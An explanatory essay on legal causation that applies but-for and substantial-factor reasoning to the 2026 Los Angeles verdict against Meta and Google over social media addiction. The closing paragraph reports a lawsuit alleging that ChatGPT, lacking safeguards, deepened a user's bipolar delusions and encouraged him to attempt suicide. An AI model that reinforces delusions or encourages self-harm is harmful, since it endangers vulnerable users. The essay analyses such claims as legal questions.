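The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, and she loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced. In the ordinary case this roughly means a probability of necessity above one half. With rates of 3 and 2 per 1,000, that probability could be anywhere from one third to 1, so the statistics alone can't show whether she meets the standard. They would be enough on their own only if exposure more than doubled the rate of harm, which would put the lower limit above one half. A smaller increase doesn't prove that she should lose, as the middle column of the table shows, but she would then need evidence about her own case. The cause doesn't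 have to be large. The council's notes quote a ruling that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it does cause harm.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied this test to social media feeds. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She argued that the design of both had addicted her and damaged her mental health. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't dispute that she had suffered, but blamed family turmoil, abuse and bullying. Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury* reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, asked in his closing argument, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?"

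That but-for question uses a baseline in which Kaley has no Instagram at all. The council's notes suggest a different baseline, because they define the conduct in question as the culpable act or omission, such as negligence or a product defect. They quote a case in which a plaintiff blamed a defect in a car for broken ankles. The issue was whether the same crash would have broken them in a car without the defect, rather than what would have happened without a car. For Instagram, the corresponding baseline is a version designed with reasonable care, or one with adequate warnings.

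The two baselines can lead to different verdicts. Suppose Kaley's distress would have been 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 with Instagram as it was, 60 with no Instagram and 45 with a more careful design. Removing Instagram would not have changed her distress, because she would also have lost something that helped her. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* that Kaley agreed Instagram had at times been a "positive outlet". Yet the negligent design added 15 points compared with the more careful one. Meta's evidence that Instagram was a refuge for her is relevant to the comparison with no Instagram, but much less relevant to the comparison with a more careful design.

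The more careful version is hard to specify. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, explains that American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jury could not hold the companies liable for showing or recommending other people's content. It could consider only design features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. But infinite scrolling affects people largely by showing them more posts. A baseline that removes the scrolling but keeps the plaintiff's exposure to posts the same would miss most of the feature's effect, while one that lets her exposure fall would also remove some harm from content.

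Much of the evidence was open to more than one reading. Meta said that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. As Dinzeo reports, one of them, Alison Pratt, testified that she had never diagnosed an addiction to social media but believed that social media had contributed to Kaley's anxiety and depression. Both statements can be true, and only contribution matters under the substantial-factor test. Kaley's lawyer cited a hospital record in which she reported suicidal thoughts because her mother had taken her phone away. Her reaction may be a sign of dependence, but it shows the effect of stopping, which differs from the effect of never having started. Google's lawyer argued that her use of YouTube had waned before autoplay and many other features existed. A feature can't have caused what happened before its release, and dates are among the few facts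 in such a case that don't depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

On 25 March the jury found against both companies. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records that Meta's negligence in designing or operating Instagram, and its failure to warn, were each a substantial factor in harming Kaley. Meta was to pay 70% of the $6 million in damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). No measurement could have produced that percentage, and the same is true of any division among joint causes.

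Critics objected to the finding on causation. Calvert quotes the Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which pointed out that Kaley had suffered domestic abuse, a known risk for mental illness, and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. Neither fact settles the question the jury faced. If abuse made her vulnerable and Instagram's design then harmed her because she was vulnerable, both were necessary for the harm, and the judge had told jurors that a second substantial factor doesn't excuse the first. The experience of most children is evidence about the average effect, and Kaley was not an average user. The critics are right, though, that her history makes it harder to know how she would have fared if Instagram had been designed differently.

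The form's question about negligence in the "design or operation" of Instagram doesn't name a feature, so nobody can tell which alternative the jurors had in mind. Some may have imagined an Instagram without beauty filters, and others one without notifications at night. The critics could have made more of this weakness. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that plaintiffs should have to identify a specific design choice, a reasonable precaution and a causal link between the failure and the injury. This requirement would make both sides argue about the same baseline, whether or not one shares the institute's wish to keep such liability narrow.

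In June the judge refused to order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley, quotes the judge's ruling that the evidence was sufficient to support the jury's finding on Instagram's design features. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Similar claims about chatbots are now reaching the courts. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and, as a result, deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He doesn't allege that ChatGPT caused his illness, so the company can't defeat his claim just by showing that he was already ill. The relevant counterfactual is the same man, in the same state, talking to a version of ChatGPT that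 has those safeguards. If the logs and the model still exist, experts could add the safeguards and replay his messages up to the first point where the replies differ. That would show how ChatGPT would have replied at that point, but the court would have to infer what he would have done after reading the reply.
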